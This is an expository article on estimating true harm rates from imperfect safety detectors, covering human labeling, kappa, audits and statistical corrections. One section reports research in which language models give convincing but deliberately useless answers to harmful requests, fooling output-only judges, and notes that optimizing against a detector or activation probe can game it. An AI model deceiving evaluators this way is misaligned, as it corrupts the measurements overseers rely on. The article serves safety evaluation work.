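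Image tests can have the same problem. The attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran on VisualErase also search for ways to bring back erased nudity, and that search may have added to NudeNet's usual false alarms. Under another attack besides UDA, NudeNet classified 19.5 percent of cases as successes, while the stricter rule again classified none as successes.

Searching for an output that passes the detector raises the chance that a harmful one gets through. Some safety filters generate several answers and show the first one the detector accepts. If every answer is harmful and the detector has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one of four gets through is 34 percent.

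### Answers that look harmful but are deliberately useless

Some models answer harmful requests with convincing instructions that don't work. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that such answers fooled every output-only judge they tested.

Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, really helping and pretending to help. Many chose to pretend, but the models differed in ways that were hard to predict. For example, Grok-4 often pretended to help, while Grok-3 rarely did. The researchers found no clear cause, so we can't conclude that training against judges taught the models to do this.

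To test the judges, researchers told models to write answers that seemed harmful but contained deliberate flaws, then removed any refusals. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. StrongREJECT also rated fakes as harmful, although it is meant to assess an answer's usefulness as well as whether the model complied. Llama Guard appeared to do best only because it also misses much of the real harm. Because the researchers asked for these fakes, the test shows how judges handle them but not how common they are in ordinary evaluations.

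Fake help can hide real progress or create the appearance of it. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 adversarial requests, gives fake help on 30 and gives real help on 10. If the judge flags both kinds of help, the reported attack success rate is 40 percent, although only 10 percent of the answers are dangerous. Training that turns the fake help into refusals lowers the reported rate to 10 percent without reducing the danger. Training that turns the real help into fake help removes the danger but leaves the reported rate at 40 percent.

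A judge can also mislead attackers who use it to guide their search. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to give fake answers and ran an automated attack against it. The attack found prompts that the HarmBench classifier scored as successful, but about 96 percent of the resulting answers were fake.

Panfilov and colleagues identified the fakes with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. On three models, probes detected over 99 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 percent of answers to ordinary requests. Evaluators need access to a model's internals to use a probe. If developers trained models to pass the probe, it would become an optimization target like any other detector.

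### How to recognize a real improvement

Optimizing against a detector can also reduce real harm. If most of what it flags is harmful, training a model to avoid flags will usually remove some harm, as it did in the Jev and NudeNet experiments. Developers need some automated measure to train against, because people can't label every output. So readers should look for evidence from a measure the developers didn't optimize against, rather than dismiss a result just because a detector helped to produce it.

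A second detector can provide such evidence if it makes different mistakes from the first. *CGCE* (2025), for example, evaluates its erasure method mainly with NudeNet. When GPT-4o mini classified the images instead, the method had the lowest unsafe rate on four of five benchmarks. This supports the method's ranking, although both detectors could miss some of the same images.

Even detectors from different developers can miss many of the same harmful answers. On a set of human-labeled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15 of those 30, whereas we would expect about 3 if the two detectors' errors were independent. Lee, Moon and colleagues also collected 10 answers from late in training that people judged harmful and Jev had confidently passed. None of the LLM judges they tried, including frontier models, caught more than one of the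 10.

Fresh human labels are stronger evidence if people label outputs from the trained model, including some that the detector passed. They can also expose errors in the second detector. Of the answers from late in training that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, people judged only 13.3 percent harmful. Qwen3Guard was useful for tracking changes during training, but it greatly overcounted the harmful answers that Jev missed.

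Held-out prompts show whether an improvement extends beyond the conditions used in development, but if the same detector scores them, the test won't reveal what that detector misses. Even a new random seed can change the result. Komaei Koma and colleagues reran prompts that had produced no nudity with the benchmark's fixed seed, using 20 new seeds. Nudity appeared in 4 to 25 percent of the images with the four standard erasure methods, and in 0.5 to 10 percent with NudeNet's guidance.

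Guidance reduced ESD's failures by 61 percent on ordinary prompts, but by only 22 percent (from 45.7 to 35.6 percent of images) on the adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell.

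## How far human judgment can serve as the reference

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need labels they can treat as correct, and these usually come from people. But people make mistakes, disagree about borderline outputs and give different answers when the question changes. Labeling mistakes can make a good detector look bad. If harm is rare, a detector can also agree with people almost all the time and still miss most of the harm.

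### Several meanings of agreement

Suppose a person and a detector each label the same 1,000 outputs. Each flags 10 as harmful, and 5 of these are the same.

| | Detector flags | Detector doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Person doesn't flag | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| **Total** | **10** | **990** | **1,000** |

Raw agreement, the share of outputs that the person and the detector label the same way, is 99 percent (990 of 1,000). Yet if the person is right, the detector misses half of the harmful outputs, and half of its flags are false alarms. A program that never flagged anything would also agree with the person 99 percent of the time.

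Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. Two raters who each flagged 1 percent of outputs at random would agree on 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.02 percent of them. Kappa measures how far the raters get from chance agreement toward perfect agreement:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

For the table, this gives (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. The program that never flags anything gets 0, and a perfect match gets 1. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to a group of raters. Its observed agreement is how often two randomly chosen raters give an output the same label, and its chance agreement depends on how often the group uses each label.

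Kappa exposes the useless program, but it also depends on how common harm is. The example detector from earlier sections, with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, has a kappa of 0.85 when half of the outputs are harmful. When 1 percent are harmful, its kappa falls to 0.25, even though raw agreement rises from 92.5 to 95 percent. Readers therefore can't compare kappas from test sets with very different shares of harmful outputs.

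Sensitivity and precision separate misses from false alarms, but they require a single correct label for each output. Researchers with several raters usually take the majority vote, which treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous one. If 60 percent of people would call an output harmful, a panel of five still has a 32 percent chance of labeling it harmless.

When human labels are the reference, rater mistakes count against the detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and a detector labels every output correctly. One person checks the outputs, catching 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the harmless ones. That person flags 90 + 99 = 189 outputs. The detector flags only 90 of these, so its measured sensitivity is 48 percent instead of 100 percent. With the majority vote of three such people as the reference, measured sensitivity would be about 97 percent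 if their errors were independent.

How ties are counted can also change a judge's measured accuracy. Kil and colleagues tested their image judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, on picking the safer image in each of 672 pairs from the MJ-Bench benchmark. It was right in 94.7 percent of the pairs where it picked one image, but in only 41.8 percent of all pairs, because it rated the two images equally safe more than half the time.

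### Twenty people check an image judge

Kil and colleagues also tested how the judge applies their four-label rubric (full, partial, safe or not relevant). They prepared 400 images from the original Stable Diffusion, SAFREE and their own method, EBSG, covering eight kinds of harm. Twenty adult volunteers cast 1,662 votes. The researchers kept the 328 images with at least three votes and compared the judge's label with the majority vote.

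The labels matched exactly for 62.2 percent of the images. Agreement rose to 82.6 percent when the researchers merged "safe" and "partial", as they do when calculating a method's safety rate. The published precision and recall figures are enough to reconstruct every combination of merged labels.

| Judge's label | People: full violation | People: safe or partial | People: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
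| Full violation | 32 | 51 | 2 | 85 |
| Safe or partial | 2 | 160 | 2 | 164 |
| Not relevant | 0 | 0 | 79 | 79 |
| **Total** | **34** | **211** | **83** | **328** |

The judge found 32 of the 34 full violations, a sensitivity of 94 percent. But it used that label 85 times, two and a half times as often as people did, so its precision was only 37.6 percent. In 51 of the 57 disagreements, the judge labeled an image a full violation and people labeled it safe or a partial violation.

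The pooled figure doesn't show this because full violations are a small part of the sample. If we changed all 85 of the judge's "full violation" labels to "safe or partial", it would miss every full violation, but its agreement with people would rise from 82.6 to 88.4 percent. An evaluator who chose a judge by pooled agreement would therefore prefer the changed version.

Agreement also varied by the kind of harm.

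| Kind of harm | Images | Exact agreement | Agreement on merged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 43 | 83.7% | 93.0% |
| Violence | 40 | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Illegal activity | 43 | 60.5% | 88.4% |
| Self-harm | 39 | 61.5% | 82.1% |
| Disturbing content | 39 | 61.5% | 82.1% |
| Hate | 42 | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Shocking content | 42 | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| Harassment | 40 | 45.0% | 70.0% |

Each row has only about 40 images, so small differences mean little, but the gap between sexual content and harassment is probably real. Nudity is visible in the picture, while harassment has to be inferred from what people seem to be doing to one another. An evaluator testing whether a model still draws bullying should use the 70 percent figure or, better, the judge's precision for harassment alone.

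Some disagreements may come from the instructions. The judge received a detailed rubric for each kind of harm, while the volunteers saw a one-paragraph version. Under the full violence rubric, for example, a cartoon style doesn't make violence less severe, and a full violation doesn't require gore. Volunteers who didn't see these rules might reasonably have chosen a milder label. The nudity rubric is also ambiguous. It lists "topless but wearing bottoms" as partial and fully exposed breasts as full, so a picture of a topless woman in jeans fits both.

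On these images, the judge's labels would give a safety rate of 50 percent, compared with 64 percent from human labels, which is why Kil and colleagues call the judge conservative. The published agreement figures combine images from all three sources, so we can't tell whether the judge is equally conservative about each erasure method.

### How much people disagree with one another

To interpret how often an automated judge matches the majority of human raters, evaluators need to know how often people agree with one another. A judge that matches the majority 80 percent of the time may be poor if individual people match the majority 95 percent of the time, or excellent if they do so only 75 percent of the time.

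Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, measured how much people agree when judging erasure quality. They showed 50 people 50 cases, each with an original image and the outputs of four erasure methods, and asked which output best removed nudity while preserving the rest of the picture. Fleiss' kappa was 0.462, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. The paper's own method, PAIR (unrelated to the jailbreak attack of the same name), received 49.2 percent of the votes. Together, these figures imply that two randomly chosen participants picked the same image roughly 64 to 72 percent of the time.

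This kappa doesn't measure how often people disagree about whether an image is harmful. Participants could agree that all four people were clothed and still disagree about which picture looked most natural. The researchers also filtered out ambiguous cases after a pilot study, so agreement would probably have been lower on a random sample.

They then gave the same cases to GPT-5.2 Thinking, which chose PAIR 74 percent of the time. The model could choose PAIR much more often than people did without being biased toward it, because the two percentages measure different things. If half of the participants preferred PAIR in every case and the others split their votes among the alternatives, PAIR would win every case with only half of the votes. A judge that always predicted the winner would then choose PAIR 100 percent of the time. To find out whether GPT-5.2 is biased, we would have to compare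 its choice with the participants' votes in each case.

People also disagree about harm itself. The largest of these studies, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment. Raters disagreed in some way on 85 percent of the comments, for example on how toxic a comment was or whether it belonged on any online platform.

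That percentage sounds extreme partly because one dissenting rater is enough to count as disagreement. If 70 percent of people would call a comment toxic, five raters will fail to be unanimous 83 percent of the time. The researchers also deliberately drew half of their sample from comments with Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, a range where raters in a pilot study had often disagreed. Raters would disagree less about ordinary web comments, most of which are harmless.

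The ratings also differed from Perspective's scores. When Perspective rated a comment as 90 percent likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. In the pilot study, comments with scores from 0.5 to 0.7 counted as "not toxic" overall, though the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag all of them.

Some of the disagreement came from who the raters were. With other factors held constant, participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. If 30 percent of other participants called a comment toxic, we would expect about 41 percent of LGBTQ+ participants to do so. People who regularly saw others being targeted online had 0.78 times the odds of those who didn't, perhaps because they had become desensitized. A model's true rate of toxic output can therefore change when a different group of people labels the same texts.

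Members of a more representative panel would still disagree. Kumar and colleagues improved Perspective's accuracy by 22 percent when they set a separate threshold for each demographic group, and by 86 percent on average when they set one for each person. This suggests that people within the same group also have quite different standards. Evaluators who publish only majority labels hide these differences, so publishing every vote is more useful.

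### How the question changes the true rate

Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Each person saw only one of these words. None of the 74 people asked about "hateful" posts mentioned off-topic or unconstructive content, compared with about 10 percent of those asked about "toxic" posts. Insults came up in about 60 percent of answers about "toxic" posts, 55 percent for "hateful" and 43 percent for "offensive". Raters who see different words may therefore apply different standards to the same text.

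The differences can be larger for chatbots, where a rater might have to decide whether the model was willing to help, whether its answer would be useful to an attacker, or whether the answer broke a written policy. The table shows 100 invented answers to requests for code that breaks into a computer. The example policy forbids all attack code and any advice on exploiting a particular flaw.

| Answer | Number | Willing to help? | Useful to an attacker? | Breaks the policy? |
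|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 50 | No | No | No |
| Refuses but reveals how to exploit the flaw | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives only general background | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| Writes attack code that doesn't work | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writes attack code that works | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Share answered "yes"** | | **45%** | **15%** | **35%** |

All three percentages are true rates, and raters could agree perfectly on the labels behind each one. But a detector built for one question will look inaccurate when researchers test it against labels for another. A detector that flagged exactly the 15 useful answers would have a sensitivity of only 22 percent against the willingness labels, because 10 of the 45 willing answers were useful.

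What human labelers should judge depends on the safety claim. The model's willingness to comply is a sensible measure of whether refusal training has changed its behavior, and the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were based on it. A claim that a model can't help someone build a weapon requires labels for how useful its responses are. A company that wants to know whether its product follows its rules needs labels based on those rules.

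Judging the response alone may not be enough when the request could be legitimate. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. The same program can help a company test its own network or help a criminal break into someone else's, and most people who ask for security help are defenders. Oathout and colleagues therefore also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before testing.

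On their 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model produced violations 44 percent of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16 percent. The size of that gap depends on where they drew the line between helpful and harmful code, because a stricter or looser definition could change one model's rate more than another's.

### Experts, other raters and the strain of labeling

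Most people can tell whether a chatbot refused a request or whether a person in a picture is naked, but few could tell whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work. Someone without the relevant training might think a confident, well-organized answer was dangerous even if it contained a mistake that made it useless, as the fake answers in Panfilov and colleagues' study did.

Oathout and colleagues want cyber experts to judge whether the programs an AI agent builds are dangerous. Experts can also define the standard in advance. Specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude and drew up indicators of worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic used the indicators to train and test a classifier on invented prompts.

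The correct labels in that test were known from the start because each conversation was written to be either harmful or harmless. Anthropic reports that the classifier correctly identified all of the harmless conversations and almost 95 percent of the harmful ones, which shows that it can recognize the patterns the experts described. But real users might hide their intentions in ways the experts hadn't thought of, and real researchers might ask harmless questions that sound more suspicious than the invented ones.

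Expertise is less decisive for toxicity. Kumar and colleagues contrast toxic comments with spam and phishing, where researchers can rely on experts for the right answer. A linguist may know more about how an insult works, but the people it targets can better judge whether it would drive them out of a conversation.

Labeling can distress anyone who does it. Kil and colleagues warned their volunteers about the content, obtained their consent and let them stop at any time. Kim, Cha and colleagues also warned participants and accepted only adults. These protections are necessary, but they can affect who supplies the labels. If the people most upset by violent images leave early, those who remain may judge such images less severely. Evaluators can check for this by recording which images people skip and when they stop.

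Pay and fatigue also matter. Kumar and colleagues paid participants $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour. To exclude inattentive people, they asked participants at the end which word the survey had used for harmful comments. This check doesn't detect attentive raters who have become numb to the material.

### When another model supplies the reference labels

Developers often avoid these costs by using a model's verdicts as the reference. Anthropic, for example, uses its own models to grade Claude's answers in safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check.

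The misuse detection method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how such results can be misread. It adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it was, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger model had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

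The 78 percent figure measures Claude's agreement with the stronger model, not the share of misuse Claude catches. Suppose the stronger model catches 80 percent of the harmful conversations and raises no false alarms. Self-assessment would then catch at least 62 percent of all harmful conversations (78 percent of 80), and 82 percent if it also caught every one the stronger model missed. The false positive rate is also measured against the stronger model, so a conversation that only Claude flagged counts as a false alarm even if it was harmful.

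Shared training makes the lower end of that range more likely. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic first trained Claude on assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It then used reinforcement learning and based part of the reward on how closely Claude's priority scores matched the teacher model's. A model trained this way can learn its teacher's mistakes. If the reference labels come from the same teacher or a closely related model, copying those mistakes improves the measured result.

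In the same report, agreement rose with model size, from about 16 percent of flagged conversations for the smallest model to 96 percent for the largest, at the same false positive rate. Larger models may be better at recognizing harm, better at imitating the teacher, or both. In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and Claude still found most of the conversations flagged for those harms. This suggests that Claude had learned more than a list of forbidden topics, although the labels still came from a model.

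Agreement with a stronger model is enough to support a claim about efficiency. Self-assessment adds less than 2 percent to the computation needed to run Claude, so the results show how much of the work of a classifier that needs more computation it can do. They can't measure the misuse that both miss.

Human review of flagged conversations can add evidence that some of the flags are correct. Self-assessment led Anthropic to one customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which the company reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. That discovery is valuable whatever the method's overall error rate, but checking flagged conversations can't reveal the violations the method missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review with the same limitation. A Claude model searched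 the contractors' conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which staff read 92. Those 92 can help estimate the model's precision if staff chose them at random, but not its sensitivity.

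## How to validate a detector and correct the rate it reports

To correct a flag rate, people have to label some outputs that the detector flagged and some that it passed. A few hundred labels are often enough to tell whether the true rate behind a reported 6 percent is closer to 2 or 10 percent, as long as the evaluator samples the right outputs and weights the labels correctly.

### The procedure

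1. Define the harm and the claim. Write down the rule that makes an output harmful, with borderline examples, and state which models, prompts and settings the claim covers.
2. Freeze the detector. Record its version, threshold and class list, or an LLM judge's full prompt, and decide in advance how to count refusals and unreadable verdicts.
3. Generate outputs from the original and the edited model with the same prompts and seeds, and score all of them. From each model, draw one random sample of flagged outputs and one of unflagged outputs.
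4. Have people label the samples blind, without knowing the detector's verdict or which model produced an output.
5. Estimate the detector's sensitivity and specificity for each model and for each category of harm that the claim mentions.
6. Correct each model's flag rate with its own labels.
7. Count the collapsed outputs, and run an unrelated detector on the same material.
8. Report the corrected rate with an interval, next to the raw flag rate and the number of labels.

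An evaluator who uses the labels to choose a better threshold has to go back to the second step and collect new labels. The new threshold will look better than it is if it is tested on the labels used to choose it.

### Writing the rule and checking the labelers

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily jailbreaks get chatbots to help with weapons and cyberattacks, and validated its automated evaluator on 600 responses. Under its rule, a response counts as harmful only if it gives specific, usable detail and serves the attacker's original goal. A response that opens with an apology still counts if the instructions follow. If the attacker asked for a script to knock a website offline, a working tool for stealing passwords doesn't count, because it doesn't serve that goal.

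Five members of the research group's red team labeled the same 10 examples, compared their answers and refined the instructions. They then divided the 600 responses among themselves, and a second person labeled a fifth of the responses. Cohen's kappa for the two sets of labels was 0.80.

The evaluator and the human labels disagreed on 84 responses. The evaluator seemed to have missed a harmful response in 74 of these and raised a false alarm in the other 10. When people relabeled the 84 responses, still blind, they confirmed 58 of the misses and 8 of the false alarms. About a fifth of the evaluator's apparent errors therefore came from doubtful human labels.

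Relabeling the responses on which the detector and the first labeler disagree is worthwhile, but relabeling only those favors the detector. If both miss the same harmful response, nobody will look at it again. Relabeling a random sample of the agreements as well would show how often this happens.

### A worked audit

Suppose an edited model produces 2,000 outputs and the detector flags 120 of them, a flag rate of 6 percent. People label 100 of the flagged outputs and 400 of the unflagged ones.

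| | Outputs | Labeled | Found harmful | Share harmful | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 36 |
| Unflagged | 1,880 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 9.4 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **500** | **32** | | **45.4** |

The estimated true rate is 45.4 out of 2,000, or 2.3 percent. The same calculation in percentages is:

**true rate = flag rate × harmful share of flags + (1 − flag rate) × harmful share of non-flags**

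**0.06 × 0.30 + 0.94 × 0.005 = 0.0227**

The raw flag rate was more than two and a half times the true rate. The detector also missed about a fifth of the harmful outputs (9.4 of 45.4).

The last column of the table gives the detector's error rates. Its sensitivity is 36 / 45.4, or 79 percent. Of the estimated 1,954.6 harmless outputs, it passed 1,870.6, so its specificity is 95.7 percent. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0.75.

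When sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the 500 labels, each labeled non-flag has to count for 4.7 outputs and each labeled flag for 1.2, because people labeled 83 percent of the flagged outputs but only 21 percent of the others. Without these weights, misses and correct passes are underrepresented, which gives an incorrect sensitivity of 94 percent (30 of 32) and an incorrect specificity of 85 percent (398 of 468).

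This way of sampling uses labels efficiently. Labeling 500 outputs chosen at random would have found about 11 harmful ones instead of 32, and it would have taken roughly 1,050 random labels to estimate the true rate as precisely as the audit did. The best way to spend 500 labels would have been to check all 120 flags and 380 non-flags, which is close to what the audit did.

### Adding an interval

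The estimate depends heavily on the two harmful outputs among the 400 non-flags. If people had found three, the estimate would have been 2.5 percent. The usual formula for a margin of error, which adds and subtracts the same amount, works poorly with such small counts. The Wilson method, a standard alternative, gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 22 to 40 percent for the harmful share of flags and 0.14 to 1.8 percent for non-flags.

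To combine the two ranges, we multiply the distance from each estimate to its upper limit by that group's share of all outputs. This gives 0.57 percentage points for flags and 1.23 for non-flags. We then square both results, add them and take the square root, which gives 1.35 points and an upper limit of 3.6 percent. The same steps with the lower limits give a combined lower limit of 1.7 percent. Another 2,000 outputs would have a slightly different flag rate, and allowing for that widens the interval to between 1.6 and 3.7 percent, still well below the raw flag rate of 6 percent.

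Suppose people had found no harm in the 400 non-flags. By the rule of three, the harmful share of non-flags could still be as high as 3/400, or 0.75 percent, which would be 14 of the 1,880 non-flagged outputs. The estimated true rate would fall to 1.8 percent, but with those 14 outputs the actual rate could be as high as 2.5 percent, and the detector's sensitivity could be 72 percent rather than 100.

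| Labeled non-flags, none harmful | Largest plausible harmful share of non-flags |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures hold only if the outputs are independent. If the 2,000 outputs come from 100 prompts with 20 seeds each, some prompts will produce many more harmful outputs than others, and the real interval will be wider. The evaluator can account for this with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation many times on randomly redrawn sets of prompts, keeping each prompt's outputs together.

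Showing that an edit made a model safer requires auditing the original model too. If the original model's true rate is 8 percent, give or take 1.5 points, the estimated reduction is 5.7 points. Combining the two intervals in the same way gives a range of 3.7 to 7.4 points. The edit clearly helped, but we can't tell from these labels whether it removed half of the harm or four fifths.

Estimates for separate categories are much less certain. If the 500 labels cover eight kinds of harm equally, each kind gets about 12 flagged outputs and 50 unflagged ones. Even if all 50 unflagged outputs are harmless, the harmful share of all unflagged outputs in that category could still be as high as 6 percent. To make a claim about self-harm specifically, an evaluator has to label a larger sample of self-harm outputs.

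### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator may already know the detector's sensitivity and specificity from another labeled set and want to correct a flag rate without labeling the new outputs. The flag-rate equation makes this possible, because it sets the flag rate equal to the false positive rate plus J times the true rate. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

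**true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J**

With the audit's figures, this is (0.06 + 0.957 − 1) / 0.75, or 2.3 percent. The result has to match because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same audit.

This formula works even when the labeled set and the set being corrected contain different shares of harmful outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction is still unbiased, provided that the detector flags harmful outputs at the same rate in both sets, and harmless outputs at the same rate in both sets. The audit's two percentages, by contrast, depend on the share of harmful outputs. For a safer model, fewer than 30 percent of flagged outputs would be harmful, even with an equally accurate detector.

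The disadvantage is a wide interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues build theirs from three sources of uncertainty, each of which grows when J is small. In our notation, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately:

**[F(1 − F) / n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / h₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se) / h₁] / J²**

F is the flag rate, T the estimated true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The detector scored n outputs, and people labeled h₀ harmless and h₁ harmful examples. When harm is rare, T² is tiny, so errors in the estimated specificity matter far more than errors in the estimated sensitivity.

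If the audit's evaluator had instead used a separate test set of 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples, the 95 percent margin would be 3.6 percentage points on either side of 2.3 percent. With 100 harmful and 400 harmless examples, the margin would shrink to 2.9 points. The interval would then run from zero to 5.2 percent, still wider than the 1.6 to 3.7 percent for an audit with the same number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend labeling about 10 examples of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

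In their test on real data, GPT-4.1-mini judged how often six chatbots' answers beat their rivals', with a tenth of the human votes used as calibration data. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate at least 95 percent of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Sometimes it is better to use the human labels on a random sample and ignore the detector. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when, assuming that the detector can score an unlimited number of outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95 percent, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 6 and 94 percent. If both are 99 percent, the range is about 1 to 99 percent. If both are below about 85 percent, human labels alone are always more precise. Safety evaluators often study rates near or below the bottom of these ranges.

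### When the correction breaks down

When J is small, small estimation errors cause large errors in the corrected rate. Q16 had a J of 0.05 on generated nude images, so an error of one percentage point in its estimated specificity would change the corrected rate by about 20 points. No realistic number of labels would make that corrected rate useful.

The formula also gives a negative rate whenever the flag rate is below the estimated false positive rate. For example, the judges in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark flagged 11.08 percent of responses as unsafe, and correcting that rate with their published error rates gives −59 percent.

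An evaluator can also get a negative rate from good data by forgetting to apply the weights. The unweighted sensitivity and specificity from our audit would give an estimated true rate of −11 percent. Small negative values may be due to chance when the true rate is close to zero. But an evaluator who rounds a negative result up to zero may hide faulty calibration and report that the system is perfectly safe.

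If the detector flags nothing, its reported rate may be impossible to correct. Zhang, Wang and Lei had this problem with the food-ordering chatbot, whose quality check caught none of 23 defects. With an estimated sensitivity of zero and no false alarms, J is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Because 23 defects is a small sample, the check's true sensitivity could be anywhere from almost zero to about 14 percent. In that case, the defect rate can only come from the human reviews.

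### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the detector's labels as rough guesses and corrects their average error. People label a random sample of outputs. The evaluator calculates how far the flag rate in that sample is above or below the human rate, and takes the difference off the flag rate of the unlabeled outputs. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight called lambda (λ) that controls how much the detector counts:

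**true rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate of unlabeled outputs − flag rate in the sample)**

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0, it ignores the detector. The software chooses the λ that should give the smallest variance.

Suppose people label a random sample of 500 of our 2,000 outputs and find 12 harmful (2.4 percent). The detector flagged 35 of the 500 (7 percent) and 85 of the other 1,500 (5.7 percent). Since the sample has a higher rate of flags than the rest, it probably has a somewhat higher rate of harm too, so 2.4 percent is likely to be a little high for all 2,000 outputs.

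Ordinary PPI subtracts the whole difference of 1.3 points, which gives 1.1 percent. This correction is too large because most flags are false alarms. In the audit, a flagged output was about 30 percentage points more likely to be harmful than an unflagged one, so one extra flag represents about 0.3 extra harmful outputs. PPI++ uses a slightly lower weight, a λ of about 0.22, because a quarter of the outputs already have human labels. Its estimate is 2.1 percent.

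*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. It proves that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels from a random sample. The table applies these formulas to our example, with the audit added for comparison. All five methods use 500 human labels.

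| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | ±2.9 points |
| PPI, random sample | ±2.2 points |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±1.3 points |
| PPI++, random sample | ±1.2 points |
| Audit of 100 flags and 400 non-flags | ±0.9 points |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are both worse here than ignoring the detector, because its false alarms outnumber the harmful outputs. PPI++ can't do much worse than the human labels alone, since it can set λ close to zero. The audit does best because it uses the detector to decide which outputs people should read.

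These rankings depend on the example. With a more accurate detector or a true rate near 50 percent, the detector's labels would add much more. Chen, Lu and colleagues also assume that the evaluator picks outputs for labeling without regard to whether the detector flagged them. An evaluator who samples flagged and unflagged outputs separately should instead use the weighted calculation from the audit.

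### Why each model needs its own labels

Labeling a new sample for every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions with known answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and explained their reasoning. A judge read the reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

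On the biology questions, Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen. The table shows what an evaluator would have concluded with each of two judges. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's errors only on Qwen's answers.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
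| Rogan–Gladen, errors measured on Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, errors measured on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw labels already made the better model look worse, and using Qwen's error rates to correct both models made this mistake about two or two and a half times larger. Neither interval for the shared correction included zero, so an evaluator would have confidently reported that the better model was much worse.

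The cause was a large difference in the judge's error rates on the two models. Mistral Large accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. When two models share one set of error rates, the false positive rate cancels out and the correction divides the raw difference by J. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33.

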